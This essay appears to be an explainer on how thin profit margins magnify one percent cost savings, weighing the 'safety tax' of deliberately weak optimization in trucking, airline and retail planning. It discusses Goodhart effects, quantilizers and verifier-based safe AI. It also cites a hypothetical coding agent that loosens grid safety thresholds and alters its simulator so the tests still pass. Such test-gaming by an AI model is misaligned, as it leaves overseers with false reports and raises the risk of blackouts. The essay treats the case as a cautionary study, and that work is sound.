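# Thin profit margins and the competitive value of a one percent efficiency gain

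## Margins, optimality gaps and deliberately weak optimization

A profit margin is the share of a firm's revenue that remains after it has paid its costs. In airlines, trucking, grocery retail and parts of power generation, that share is a few percent in an ordinary year and sometimes nothing. Firms in these industries therefore put a lot of effort into planning which truck takes each load, which crew flies each aircraft and which power stations run at each hour. Software already does much of this work, usually by searching for the cheapest plan.

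Some AI safety researchers argue that a powerful planning system should sometimes deliberately stop short of the best-scoring plan. This approach, called weak, mild, soft or limited optimization, gives up some performance to protect against mistakes in the goal that people gave the system. Whether a firm with a thin margin can afford to give up that performance depends partly on accounting.

### Margins on one income statement

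Take an invented trucking firm with revenue of $100 million a year.

| Line | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 100.00 |
| Direct costs of haulage (drivers, fuel, repairs) | 84.00 |
| Gross profit | 16.00 |
| Overheads (offices, sales, insurance, depreciation) | 12.00 |
| Operating profit | 4.00 |
| Interest | 1.00 |
| Tax | 0.75 |
| Net profit | 2.25 |

Gross margin is gross profit divided by revenue, which is 16% for this firm. Operating margin is operating profit, before interest and tax, divided by revenue, or 4%. Net margin is profit after interest and tax divided by revenue, or 2.25%. Trucking firms tend to quote the operating ratio instead, which is operating expenses divided by revenue, so lower is better. This firm spends 84 plus 12 to earn 100, so its operating ratio is 96%. The operating ratio and the operating margin always add up to 100%. Operating margin is more useful than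 net margin for judging a planning system, because better routes change the fuel bill but not the firm's loans or tax rate.

A business with a thin margin can still earn its owners a good return. Return on capital is operating profit divided by the money invested in the business, which equals the operating margin multiplied by revenue per dollar of capital. Suppose the trucking firm leases most of its vehicles and needs only $25 million of capital. Each dollar of capital then brings in four dollars of revenue, and the return is 4% times four, or 16%. A hydroelectric dam with a 50% margin might earn a lower return. If it had revenue of $20 million and capital of $250 million, its return would be 4%. The thin margin does leave the trucking firm exposed, because its $4 million profit is the small difference between revenue and costs, and a modest percentage change in either would change that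 profit substantially.

### The optimality gap

A van leaves a depot, visits customers A, B and C, and returns. Driving from the depot to A costs $20, from A to B $30, from B to C $25, and from C back to the depot $25. The roads between A and C and between B and the depot cost $28 each. If we ignore the direction of travel, there are three possible loops. The order A, B, C costs $100, A, C, B costs $101, and B, A, C costs $111.

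If the planner picks the $101 loop, its plan has an optimality gap of 1%, meaning it costs 1% more than the best possible plan. With three customers, nobody would settle for that. With twenty, there are more than a billion billion loops, too many for any computer to list. Planning software instead calculates a lower bound, a cost that it can prove no plan will beat. If the best plan so far costs $101 and the bound is $99, the true gap is at most about 2%, and many firms tell the software to stop there and send the van out.

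Optimality gaps are common, and most of them have nothing to do with safety. The general idea that real decision makers have limited information and computing power goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. He thought the perfectly rational "economic man" was a poor model of any actual organism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. An optimality gap is also measured within the planner's model, and the realised gap, the part that shows up in actual fuel and wage bills, may be smaller.

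### Why anyone would stop short on purpose

The safety argument for weak optimization would still apply if faster computers removed the need to save computing time. People write down an objective, such as "minimise cost", and a list of rules, but both leave out things that people care about. A stronger search is more likely to find plans that score better on the objective at the expense of those things.

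Suppose the written rules require ten hours off duty between shifts. The firm's dispatchers have always left twelve or thirteen and kept each driver's starting time steady through the week, but nobody wrote these practices down. The firm then installs a stronger planner, which finds a roster that is 1% cheaper. Shifts last thirteen hours and breaks exactly ten, so a driver who starts at six on Monday morning starts at five on Tuesday and at two by Friday. Drivers also have to commute, eat and wash in those ten hours. The roster breaks no rule, but it saves money by cutting the drivers' rest. A weaker planner, or a dispatcher with a spreadsheet, probably wouldn't have found it.

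Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, people care about many attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the machine's objective includes only some of them. If the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Applied to the trucking example, the proof is that if drivers had any more rest than the ten-hour rule requires, the planner could still trade some of it for lower cost, so it would not have finished optimizing.

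The paper notes that this result is not necessarily bad. If ten hours is plenty, a roster that gives everyone ten hours is fine. The damage depends on how low the floor is and how much people lose before reaching it. In the paper's worked example, the designers of a content recommender value four things but reward only two. As the system optimizes, total value rises at first and later falls below where it began. Weak optimization is an attempt to stop near the point where total value is highest.

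Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks what we want stops tracking it once we optimize for it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) distinguishes several mechanisms, and the one it calls extremal matters most here. Strong optimization reaches cases outside the ordinary range where the measure and the goal agreed. There may be no sign of this divergence under weak optimization, so a firm could test its planner for months at a weak setting and learn little about what happens at the strongest one.

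*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which accepting a slightly lower score leads to much higher quality. A language model can give three answers, the first two with probability 49% each and the third with probability 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed proxy score rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy looks sound over the model's ordinary output because better answers tend to score higher. However, a maximizer always picks the third answer and gets a quality of 0.4, while the unmodified model averages 0.743. The first answer scores only about 3% below the maximum, and its quality is more than twice that of the third. The numbers are invented to illustrate the effect, so they are not evidence of how often it occurs in real planning problems.

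A small error in the objective does only small harm if the error is small for every available plan. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the bound: if the written objective differs from the true one by at most ε for every available plan, then the plan that maximizes the written objective falls short of the true best by at most 2ε. For example, if a trucking firm's model misjudges the full cost of each roster by no more than $1, the roster it ranks best is within $2 of the best there is, because that roster can look up to $1 cheaper than it is and the best one up to $1 more expensive. A planner with that guarantee has no need to limit its optimization. But firms rarely have it, because they know only that the error is small on the rosters they have tried, and a strong search turns up plans that nobody has tried.

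The firm could and should add a rule about starting times. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that designers can patch any single failure once they have seen it, but worry that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. They describe a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Because most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensors, the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes reduce the number of outages but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

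They also prove that, for a capable enough agent, a safe objective would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what people want, and that limited optimization can do better than none. They call the second result Goldilocks' Law. The first result assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, or at best that outcomes fall into groups with this property. But someone who knows that exhausted drivers are dangerous on Monday also knows that they are dangerous on Tuesday. The second result shows that a right amount of optimization exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. The argument is stronger for AI agents that write code and operate other systems than for a dispatch office's routing program, which can only choose among rosters and cannot rewrite its own tests.

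### Ways of stopping short

A satisficer is a decision maker that accepts any option that meets a set threshold. A dispatcher who takes the first roster that costs less than $102,000 is satisficing, but the exhausting roster is also under that limit. *Mild optimization*, a reference entry on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong, also objects that a threshold permits mild solutions without excluding extreme ones. A satisficer that can modify itself might even become a maximizer, because maximizing also meets the threshold.

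A quantilizer tries to avoid that problem by starting from a base distribution, meaning the range of plans that a trusted process such as a team of human dispatchers would produce, with their probabilities. It then picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of them. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of the proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor, calls the result a compromise between a human and a maximizer. A firm might have its planner generate a thousand rosters of the sort its dispatchers write, rank them by cost and draw one at random from the cheapest hundred. The roster that wears everyone out will seldom be among the thousand, and if it is, it will seldom be the one drawn. On the three answers above, a quantilizer that draws from the top half would give the first answer 96% of the time and reach an average quality of 0.88, better than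 both the maximizer and the untouched model. The method depends heavily on the base distribution, so if tired drivers are normal at the firm, a quantilizer's rosters will tire them too.

Another approach leaves the search unchanged and checks its output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what the modellers are unsure of. A safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't, in a form outsiders can audit. For the trucking firm, the world model would cover roads, traffic and shift lengths, the specification would include the ten-hour rule, and drivers would receive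 only rosters that the verifier had certified.

Such a certificate is useful, but it holds only relative to the model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most one chance in a thousand of being wrong on any given day, a guarantee proved for a whole year deserves at least about 69% confidence, which is much less than the word "proof" suggests. Omissions in the specification are harder to quantify. If the verifier checks only that every driver gets ten hours off, a roster that gives every driver exactly ten hours, at a different time each night, will pass. Once a plan satisfies the specification, pushing further on its rules gains nothing, so a cost-minimizing search looks for savings in what the specification omits. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this danger and conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate when the system under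 it plans well. A firm that doubts its specification is that accurate could keep the verifier and also limit how hard the planner searches.

Deliberately weak optimization would cost money. The safety tax is what a user gives up by choosing a safer system over the best less safe one, and a high tax gives people a reason to skip the safety measure. A planner that stops at $101 when $100 was available raises the cost of everything it plans by 1%. A software company with a 40% profit margin could easily absorb that, but it would matter much more to a firm whose whole profit is a few percent of revenue.

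## How a one percent cost saving becomes a large change in profit

The invented trucking firm takes in $100 million a year, spends $96 million and keeps $4 million as operating profit. If better planning cut every cost by 1%, the firm would spend $0.96 million less. That is slightly under 1% of its revenue, but it would raise operating profit by 24%.

No planning system can change every cost. Suppose the firm's routing software affects fuel, drivers' hours and wear on the trucks, which together cost $40 million, but not insurance or office rent. The controlled cost share, the fraction of total cost that the system can change, is then $40 million out of $96 million, or about 42%. Cutting that $40 million by 1% saves $0.4 million and raises operating profit by 10%.

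The same calculation works for any profitable firm. Let R be revenue and m the operating margin, so that operating profit is mR and total cost is (1 − m)R. A system that controls a share s of total cost, and saves a fraction g of what it controls, saves s × g × (1 − m)R. Dividing this by mR gives the proportion by which operating profit rises:

s × g × (1 − m) / m

The last part, (1 − m)/m, is total cost divided by operating profit. The formula assumes that the firm keeps selling the same amount at the same price. If a firm deliberately weakens its planner and this raises its controlled costs by 1%, operating profit falls by as much as a 1% saving would have added.

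With g at 1%, operating profit rises by these amounts:

| Operating margin | System controls all costs | System controls 30% of costs | System controls 10% of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 30% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 49% | 15% | 4.9% |
| 4% | 24% | 7.2% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 9% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

If a firm has a 1% profit margin and its planner can affect only a tenth of its costs, a 1% saving on that tenth raises profit by 9.9%. A firm with a 10% margin would have to cut all its costs by 1% to raise profit by 9%. At a 30% margin, the same cut would raise profit by only 2.3%.

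### Airlines in 2025 and 2026

Airlines are a useful real example because their trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), publishes accounts for the whole industry. IATA's *Global Outlook for Air Transport* (June 2026) contains an estimate for 2025 and a forecast for 2026. Amounts here are in billions of dollars, and percentages in brackets are shares of operating profit.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
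|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,065 | 1,165 |
| Operating expenses | 989 | 1,117 |
| Operating profit | 76.4 | 48.0 |
| Operating margin | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| 1% of all costs | 9.9 (13%) | 11.2 (23%) |
| 1% of the fuel bill | 2.5 (3.3%) | 3.5 (7.3%) |
| 1% of the labour bill | 2.6 (3.4%) | 2.7 (5.6%) |

Fuel makes up 31.4% of costs in the 2026 forecast, and a flight-planning system can reduce the amount burned on every flight, though not the price per barrel. Crew scheduling affects a smaller share of costs, because labour is 24.2% of the total and that includes mechanics, check-in staff and managers. If pilots and cabin crew accounted for half of labour costs, a 1% saving on crew costs would add just under 3% to operating profit.

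In 2025 the same savings were worth only about half as much relative to profit. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in February 2026 cut off a large part of the world's oil supply. IATA expects jet fuel to average $152 a barrel in 2026, up from $90, and operating profit to fall by 37%. A 1% fuel saving more than doubles as a share of profit because the fuel bill grows while profit shrinks. IATA calls fuel efficiency a critical source of competitive advantage when fuel is this expensive.

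The effect was more extreme in 2022, when airlines were still recovering from the pandemic and made an operating profit of $11.3 billion on costs of $727 billion. One percent of those costs equaled 64% of operating profit, even though it was a smaller amount than in 2025, $7.3 billion compared with $9.9 billion.

The effect on shareholders would be even larger, because a lower fuel bill doesn't change an airline's interest payments. IATA (2026) expects a net profit of $23.0 billion in 2026. If tax took a quarter of an $11.2 billion saving, the remaining $8.4 billion would raise net profit by 36%. With 5.1 billion passengers, airlines would spend about $220 and earn a net profit of $4.50 per passenger, so a 1% cost saving would be worth $2.20 per passenger. The 2% net margin is low even for airlines, but the industry's net margin has never exceeded 5%, according to IATA's *Profits and Margins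 to Shrink in 2026* (2026).

IATA plans its next update for December 2026. It was still using the June figure of $4.50 per passenger later in the year, according to Gestión's *IATA advierte que la subida del combustible amenaza la rentabilidad*.

Margins vary a lot by region, and so does the gain from a 1% cut in all costs:

| Region | Operating margin, 2025 | Gain in operating profit | Operating margin, 2026 | Gain in operating profit |
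|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 4.8% | 20% | 2.5% | 39% |
| Asia Pacific | 5.6% | 17% | 3.5% | 28% |
| Europe | 6.7% | 14% | 4.6% | 21% |
| North America | 6.4% | 15% | 4.4% | 22% |
| Latin America | 14.0% | 6% | 10.9% | 8% |
| Middle East | 13.6% | 6% | −2.7% | none (loss) |

A firm with heavy debts can have a healthy operating margin and still depend on small savings. Latin American airlines have a comfortable margin in this table, but they pay a lot of interest. IATA forecasts that they will make $6.2 billion in operating profit in 2026 but only $1.2 billion in net profit. Cutting their costs by one percent would save about $0.5 billion before tax, or roughly two-fifths of that net profit.

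Airlines also earn less than their cost of capital, which is the return that lenders and shareholders require given the risk. IATA puts that cost at about 8.5% for 2026 and expects airlines to earn a return on invested capital of 4.3%. If tax continued to take the same share of operating profit, a 1% cut in all costs would raise that return to about 5.3%, and a cut of about 4% would raise it to 8.5%.

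IATA lobbies governments for lower taxes and charges, so it has a reason to stress how little airlines earn. But the consultancy McKinsey reached a similar conclusion for 2025, calculating that airlines lost $12.8 billion once the cost of capital is included, according to the Financial Express article *Rising fuel costs, aircraft delays may slow air travel growth, McKinsey warns*. Cutting all costs by 1% that year would have covered about three-quarters of the loss, before tax. McKinsey also found that around 40% of airlines earned their cost of capital in each of the past three years, so the industry average is a poor guide to how a saving would affect any particular airline.

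### Raising prices by one percent instead

*Managing Price, Gaining Profit* (Marn and Rosiello, 1992) is the classic statement of this kind of arithmetic, applied mainly to prices. It uses the average accounts of 2,463 companies to calculate how much a 1% improvement in each of four things would add to operating profit. A higher price would add 11.1%, lower variable costs (those that grow with sales, such as materials) 7.8%, higher volume 3.3%, and lower fixed costs (those that do not grow with sales, such as rent) 2.3%.

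All four numbers follow from one income statement. A 1% price rise adds 1% of revenue to profit, so an 11.1% gain in profit implies a margin of about 9%. On revenue of $100, the other figures imply variable costs of about $70 and fixed costs of about $21. Cutting both kinds of cost by 1% raises profit by 10.1%, which matches the formula for a 9% margin. Selling 1% more adds 1% to both revenue and variable costs, so profit rises by 11.1% minus 7.8%, or 3.3%.

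Price has a clear lead in this comparison partly because Marn and Rosiello split costs into two categories. A 1% price rise increases profit by exactly one percentage point more than a 1% cut in all costs, whatever the margin. For airlines in 2026, 1% more revenue from higher prices would add 24.3% to operating profit, and 1% off all costs would add 23.3%. The gap is much larger when a price rise is compared with savings from a planning system that controls only part of the costs. A 1% fuel saving would add less than a third as much to airlines' profit as a 1% rise in everything they charge, including cargo rates and baggage fees, if the higher prices drove no customers away.

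Later versions of the comparison give smaller numbers. Marn (2010), using five-year averages for large companies around the world, put the gain from price at 8.7% and the gain from the two kinds of cost at a combined 7.7%. McKinsey's *Bringing discipline to pricing* gives almost 8% for price across the S&P 1000, a group of American companies. The numbers differ because the samples have different average margins. A gain of 8.7% implies an average margin of about 11.5%. For an airline with a 4% margin, any of these averages would underestimate the effect by more than half.

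Pricing matters to airlines too, even though carrying one more passenger costs them little. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the marketing professor David Reibstein asked Marn whether pricing matters as much in such industries. Marn replied that it is "crucially important in all situations", because firms with high fixed costs often have very high gross margins and much lower operating profits. The same reasoning applies to cost savings. An airline's gross margin is a poor guide to how much it would gain from a better planner, because the fixed costs still have to come out of it.

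More importantly, a price rise can reduce sales because customers notice it, whereas a saving on fuel carries no such risk. On Marn and Rosiello's average accounts, a 1% price rise increases what the firm keeps after variable costs from about $30 to $31 on every $100 of sales. If sales volume then fell by more than about 3%, the firm would have been better off leaving the price alone.

Marn and Rosiello's main example is a car battery maker they call Castle, which earned about 7% on sales. By withdrawing discounts it could not justify, Castle raised its average price by 3% in a year. Volume stayed flat and operating profit rose by 42%. At a 7% margin, a 1% price rise adds about 14% to profit if nothing else changes, so a 3% rise should add about 42%. The steady volume is more interesting, because the market had far too many batteries. But this is one partly disguised case from two pricing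 consultants, and we can't infer from it how often customers would stay after a price rise.

### Where the formula misleads

As the margin approaches zero, the formula gives absurdly large percentages. A firm that makes $10,000 on revenue of $100 million would increase its profit by about 10,000% if it cut all its costs by 1%. The trucking firm, with the same revenue, would increase its $4 million profit by 24%, even though both firms would save roughly $1 million.

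A percentage change in profit is meaningless for a firm that is losing money. Middle Eastern airlines expect to spend about $72 billion in 2026 and make an operating loss of $1.9 billion. Cutting costs by 1% would reduce the loss to about $1.2 billion, but the formula gives minus 38%, which looks like a fall in profit. In such cases, the change in the margin, s × g × (1 − m), is a safer measure. For a 1% cut in all costs, it is about one percentage point, whether the margin moves from 4% to 5% or from −2.7% to −1.7%.

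A saving that raises profit by a large percentage can still be small compared with ordinary swings in profit. In December 2025, IATA expected airlines to make an operating profit of $72.8 billion in 2026. Six months later, it lowered its forecast to $48.0 billion. The $24.8 billion drop is more than twice what airlines would gain from a 1% cut in all costs, and seven times what they would gain from a 1% cut in the fuel bill. In the meantime, IATA had also raised its estimate of 2025 operating profit by $9.4 billion, partly because it had gathered data on more Asian airlines, so the downgrade was probably larger on a consistent basis.

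The same is true of a single company. LBC's *British Airways owner sees profits hit by soaring jet fuel costs* reported that operating profit at International Airlines Group, which owns British Airways, fell by 15.9% to €1.73 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a drop of about €330 million. Fuel costs had risen by 30.4%, and air traffic control failures had disrupted flights. The group expects to spend €8.9 billion on fuel over the year, so a 1% saving would be worth about €22 million a quarter, or a fifteenth of the drop. That saving would still be worth having, and it would recur every year, but a manager would learn almost nothing about a new planner from one quarter's profit.

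These swings give airlines a reason to pay for some slack. IATA argues that in volatile conditions flexibility matters more than running as lean as possible, and it expects airlines to keep extra staff to cope with disruption. It forecasts that capacity per employee will fall by 0.5% in 2026. If labour costs rose by 0.5% as a result, airlines would spend about $1.4 billion more, or nearly 3% of operating profit. Longer routes and inexperienced recruits explain some of the decline, so airlines aren't choosing all of it. Even so, airlines are paying for protection against worse outcomes despite a 4% margin, which is the same kind of trade that weak optimization involves.

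Finally, the formula holds prices fixed, but airlines can raise them when fuel costs more for every airline, as in the fuel shock. The airlines' fuel bill rises by $98 billion between 2025 and 2026, which would turn 2025's operating profit of $76.4 billion into a loss of about $22 billion if nothing else changed. IATA still forecasts a profit for 2026, though a smaller one of $48.0 billion, because it expects revenue to rise by $100 billion, largely through higher fares and fees.

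Currency movements have a similar effect. IATA estimates that airlines pay 55–60% of their costs in dollars. If a 1% fall in the dollar changed only those costs, the formula would give a gain of 7–8% on the operating profit that IATA expected in December. But airlines also earn 50–55% of their revenue in dollars, and IATA puts the actual gain in profit at about 1%. Lower revenue could similarly offset cost savings if every airline bought the same planning software and competition then pushed fares down. An airline that made the saving alone would keep more of it, at least until its rivals made the same saving.

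## Trucking and retail logistics: which costs better planning can reach

American trucking companies kept even less of their revenue in 2025 than airlines did. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the industry's non-profit research organisation, surveys carriers' costs every year. Running a truck cost an average of $2.336 a mile in 2025, the highest figure ATRI (2026) has recorded. Refrigerated carriers and truckload carriers, which fill a whole trailer for one customer, both had average operating margins below 1%. Tank carriers averaged 4.0%, while flatbed carriers lost 0.5% of revenue.

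ATRI's figure of $2.336 a mile covers the truck and the driver but not the office. A truckload carrier with those costs, revenue of $2.50 a mile and a 0.9% margin would have about 14 cents a mile of overheads and 2.25 cents of profit. Cutting the cost of running its trucks by 1% would save 2.3 cents a mile, roughly doubling its profit. The average truck covers 85,991 miles a year, so the saving would be worth about $2,000 per truck.

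The average cost only approximates truckload carriers' costs. These carriers make up 57.3% of the industry but only 33.3% of ATRI's respondents, according to FreightWaves' *Trucking costs outpaced consumer inflation in ’25*. Less-than-truckload carriers, which combine many customers' shipments in one trailer, are heavily over-represented and much more profitable. Their margin was 11.6% in 2024 and barely changed in 2025, so cutting all their costs by 1% would raise profit by only about 8%.

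Trucking is cyclical, and 2024 was a bad year. Truckload margins were 8% in 2022, 3% in 2023 and −2.3% in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *ATRI report*. At the 2022 margin, a 1% cut in all costs would have added 11.5% to profit. The case for pursuing small savings is much stronger at the bottom of the cycle than at the top. Freight rates recovered in 2026, and Overdrive's *Trucking's 2025 operating costs hit all-time high* suggests that some operators could earn close to what they did in the pandemic boom.

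### What a mile costs

The table combines equipment, repair, tire and insurance costs from ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) with driver costs from Lockridge's *Trucking Fleets Faced Record Operating Costs During Third Year of Freight Recession* (2026). The fuel figure is the difference between ATRI's totals with and without fuel, and the figure for tolls and permits is the remainder.

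| Cost | Cents per mile | Share | What planning can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver wages | 81.8 | 35% | Miles driven and time spent waiting, but not pay rates |
| Fuel | 48.2 | 21% | Miles driven and speed, but not the price of diesel |
| Truck and trailer payments | 40.4 | 17% | Miles covered by each truck, but not its price |
| Repair and maintenance | 21.5 | 9% | Wear, but not the price of parts |
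| Driver benefits | 21.0 | 9% | Very little |
| Insurance premiums | 10.6 | 5% | Very little in the short run |
| Tolls and permits | 5.1 | 2% | Tolls, through the choice of route |
| Tires | 5.0 | 2% | Miles driven |

Wages, fuel, repairs and tires come to 156.5 cents a mile, or two-thirds of the total. If a routing program cut all four by 1%, it would save about 1.6 cents a mile, which is 70% of the profit in the example above. That assumes the carrier pays its drivers by the mile, as many long-haul carriers do. If it pays a fixed salary, a shorter route saves no wages unless the driver can use the time to haul something else. Cutting only fuel, repairs and tires by 1% would save about three-quarters of a cent a mile, or 33% of profit.

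Empty miles are the obvious target for load-matching software. Trucks ran empty for 16.7% of their miles in 2024, and the share stayed high in 2025. Suppose better matching cuts the empty share to 15.7% while the carrier hauls the same freight the same distance. The carrier then drives about 1.2% fewer miles. If wages, fuel, repairs and tires fall in proportion, it saves 1.9 cents for every mile it used to drive, which is equal to about four-fifths of its profit. The actual saving would be a little smaller, because an empty truck burns less fuel than a loaded one.

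Time at the loading dock is harder to reduce. Trucks spent an average of 1 hour and 38 minutes at each stop in 2024, so a driver who made one pickup and one delivery in a day spent, on average, more than three hours at docks. A scheduling program can book better appointments and avoid slow customers, but how long a truck waits depends mostly on the customer's warehouse.

Planning can spread a truck's fixed payments over more miles. Average mileage per truck rose by 4% in 2025, from 82,677 to 85,991. At the old mileage, the same payments would have cost about 42.0 cents a mile instead of 40.4, so the extra driving saved 1.6 cents a mile. However, repair costs also rose that year, by 1.7 cents a mile. ATRI links that increase to older trucks and heavier use, and tariffs probably contributed too. A planner whose objective included truck payments but not repairs would have counted the whole 1.6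 cents as a gain.

Better planning has even less influence on insurance premiums. They rose by 3.9% in 2025 even though crash rates had been falling, because each crash and lawsuit costs more. Large fleets also carry part of this risk themselves. Those with more than 1,000 trucks pay 7.6 cents a mile in premiums, 5.4 cents in deductibles and self-insured losses, and 3.6 cents in litigation. If a cheaper but more tiring driver roster raised litigation costs, deductibles and self-insured losses by a quarter, the extra 2.25 cents a mile would cancel almost all of a 1% saving on truck operating costs.

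The cost of replacing drivers could also rise. FreightWaves reported that annual driver turnover at truckload carriers with more than 1,000 trucks was 70.7% in 2025, and that the average starting bonus across the carriers surveyed was $1,733. If a driver quits over a worse schedule and the firm pays the replacement a typical bonus, the bonus uses up most of that truck's $2,000 saving for the year, before any spending on recruitment and training.

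Software can also save money in the office. Carriers cut their non-driver staff by an average of 7.8% in 2025. ATRI presents this as austerity and doesn't attribute it to automation, but a program that does a dispatcher's work could reduce the payroll. The schedules wouldn't have to be any better than before to produce this saving, so a deliberately weak planner could deliver it as well as a strong one.

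Planners have little control over fuel prices. Cutting fuel use by 1% saves about half a cent a mile, but the cost of fuel rose from 30.8 to 64.1 cents a mile between 2020 and 2022, according to figures in *Trucking 101* (Murray, 2025). That increase was about 70 times the saving. Many carriers can pass on higher fuel prices through a surcharge, so the increase didn't all come out of profit. But a carrier whose contracts lacked a surcharge could not have made up the difference with better routes.

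### On-board computers in the 1990s

Some of the best evidence on the value of better dispatching comes from the 1990s, when trucking firms were putting computers in their cabs. Hubbard (2003), in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity*, compared two kinds of these computers. Trip recorders logged speed, hard braking and engine faults, but dispatchers could read the log only after the truck returned to base. More advanced systems also tracked the truck, often by satellite, and let dispatchers message the driver on the road. Before these systems, drivers far from base typically stopped every three or four hours to phone in.

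Both devices help a manager supervise drivers, but only the advanced one helps a dispatcher find a truck's next load while the truck is still moving. By comparing the two, Hubbard could estimate how much of the gain came from better planning and how much from closer supervision.

Hubbard used US Census Bureau surveys of randomly selected trucks, which covered about 36,000 tractors in 1992 and 23,000 in 1997. His main outcome was loaded miles, the miles a truck drove with cargo. Simply comparing trucks with and without computers would have been misleading, because firms may install computers on the trucks they already expect to keep busiest. He therefore wanted to measure loaded miles per shift in use, but the surveys recorded only how many weeks each truck was used.

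He solved this using the trucks' ages. He assumed that an old truck can cover as many miles in a shift as a new one but goes out on fewer shifts. Suppose new trucks are in use for 10% more weeks than old ones and cover 20% more loaded miles. Under his assumption, the extra miles all come from extra shifts, so 10% more weeks means 20% more shifts. Now suppose trucks with computers are also in use for 10% more weeks than trucks without them, but cover 25% more loaded miles. Extra shifts account for 20 points of that difference, and more loaded miles per shift account for the other 5.

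In the 1997 data, trucks with advanced computers covered 12.7% more loaded miles per shift than comparable trucks with no computer. Hubbard equates this to about five fewer hours of empty or idle time in a 40-hour week. About 10 percentage points of the gain came from tracking and messaging, and trip recorders alone had no clear effect. Since a quarter of trucks had the advanced systems, he estimated that the industry was using its capacity 3.3% better, which was worth about $16 billion a year.

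The gains were uneven. Equipped long-haul vans that carried freight for the general public made up 5.5% of the industry's trucks but produced 36% of the total improvement. Trucks working under contract gained less, probably because many ran regular routes, so dispatchers already knew where they would go next.

Hubbard found no effect in 1992, four or five years after the computers first went on sale. He suggests that dispatchers needed time to learn to use the new information, and that software improved in the meantime, for example by showing trucks on a map instead of in a list. The 1992 result makes the 1997 result more credible, because if well-run firms had been the first to buy computers, their trucks should already have looked more productive in 1992. The 1997 estimate also barely changed when he controlled for the state where the truck was based and the products it carried. But he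 couldn't rule out that unusually efficient firms had adopted the computers between the two surveys.

If a truck drives 12.7% more loaded miles in time when it used to stand idle, its cost per mile falls by less than 12.7%, because the carrier also buys more fuel and pays more wages. The carrier saves by spreading truck payments, benefits and insurance over more miles. At 2025 prices those three costs total 72 cents a mile, and 12.7% more miles would reduce them to about 64 cents. The 8-cent saving is 3.5% of the cost per mile, more than three times the profit of the carrier with the 0.9% margin. The saving would be larger if the truck filled miles that it used to drive empty.

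The computers improved planning mainly by giving dispatchers better information. A more exhaustive search through the same information might have gained much less. A firm that deliberately limited its planner's search could still track every truck and message every driver, so it would probably keep most of this benefit. Hubbard's estimate is therefore a poor guide to what weak optimization would cost, although it shows that better information can matter a great deal for planning.

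### Convoy and the freight market

Convoy, a freight broker built on algorithms that matched loads with carriers, closed in 2023. A broker finds a carrier to haul a customer's load, since it owns no trucks, and earns the difference between what the customer pays and what the carrier charges.

Suppose a customer pays $2,000 for a load, the carrier receives $1,700, and the broker keeps $300, or 15%. If better matching cuts the carrier's costs for the trip by 1%, the carrier saves at most $17 and will want to keep some of that. If freight rates fall by 10% and the broker's share stays at 15%, the broker earns $30 less on the load. The broker will probably handle fewer loads as well, while its programmers and sales staff cost as much as before.

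Convoy closed during the freight recession that began in 2022, when the falling market would have hurt it even with an excellent algorithm. Freight rates can move by much more than a plausible gain from matching. In the first quarter of 2026, for example, the spot rate (the price of a one-off load) rose from $2.27 to $2.54 a mile before fuel, according to U.S. Bank's *Freight Payment Index* (2026). That 27-cent rise is more than eleven times 1% of the per-mile cost of running a truck, and rates can also fall. Matching wasn't enough to keep Convoy in business, but the company's failure doesn't show that its matching was poor.

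The same algorithm may also be worth more to a company that owns trucks. Hubbard notes that an intermediary that owns trucks has a stronger incentive to find complementary loads because it keeps more of the benefit. A carrier that fills an empty return trip keeps the revenue, while a broker that arranges the same trip has to share the gain with the truck's owner, who could take the next load from somebody else.

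### Walmart's stores and warehouses

Retailers spend most of their money on goods, so improving delivery routes has a smaller effect. Suppose a retailer spends 3% of its sales on distribution and has an operating margin of 4%. Cutting distribution costs by 1% would save 0.03% of sales and raise operating profit by 0.75%. Walmart gained much more than that from logistics, mainly because of where it put its stores and warehouses.

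Walmart wanted its trucks to reach any store from a distribution centre within a day. According to Tuck School of Business' *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* (2002), the company placed each centre where it could eventually serve 150 to 200 stores. It built the first stores near the edge of the centre's service area, then filled in the space closer to the centre. The centres ran day and night and used cross-docking, in which workers receive goods on one side of the building while filling store orders on the other, so goods that move straight across spend little time in storage.

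Kmart opened its first store in 1962, the same year as Walmart, but scattered its stores around the country. The economist Thomas Holmes says in fedgazette's *Thomas J. Holmes on Wal-Mart's location strategy* that Kmart also lacked Walmart's daily deliveries and early communications technology. He thought a customer walking into the two stores might not have noticed much difference. *Competing on capabilities* (Stalk, Evans and Shulman, 1992) uses Walmart as an example of how the basis of competition between companies was changing.

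By one rough estimate, distribution costs are 2–3% of the cost of goods for Walmart and 4–5% for other retailers. If goods cost 76 cents for every dollar of sales, the two-point difference equals about 1.5% of sales. For a retailer with a 4% operating margin, that is more than a third of its operating profit. A competitor could hardly close this gap by improving its delivery routes, since even if distribution costs were 3% of sales, cutting them by 10% would save only 0.3% of sales.

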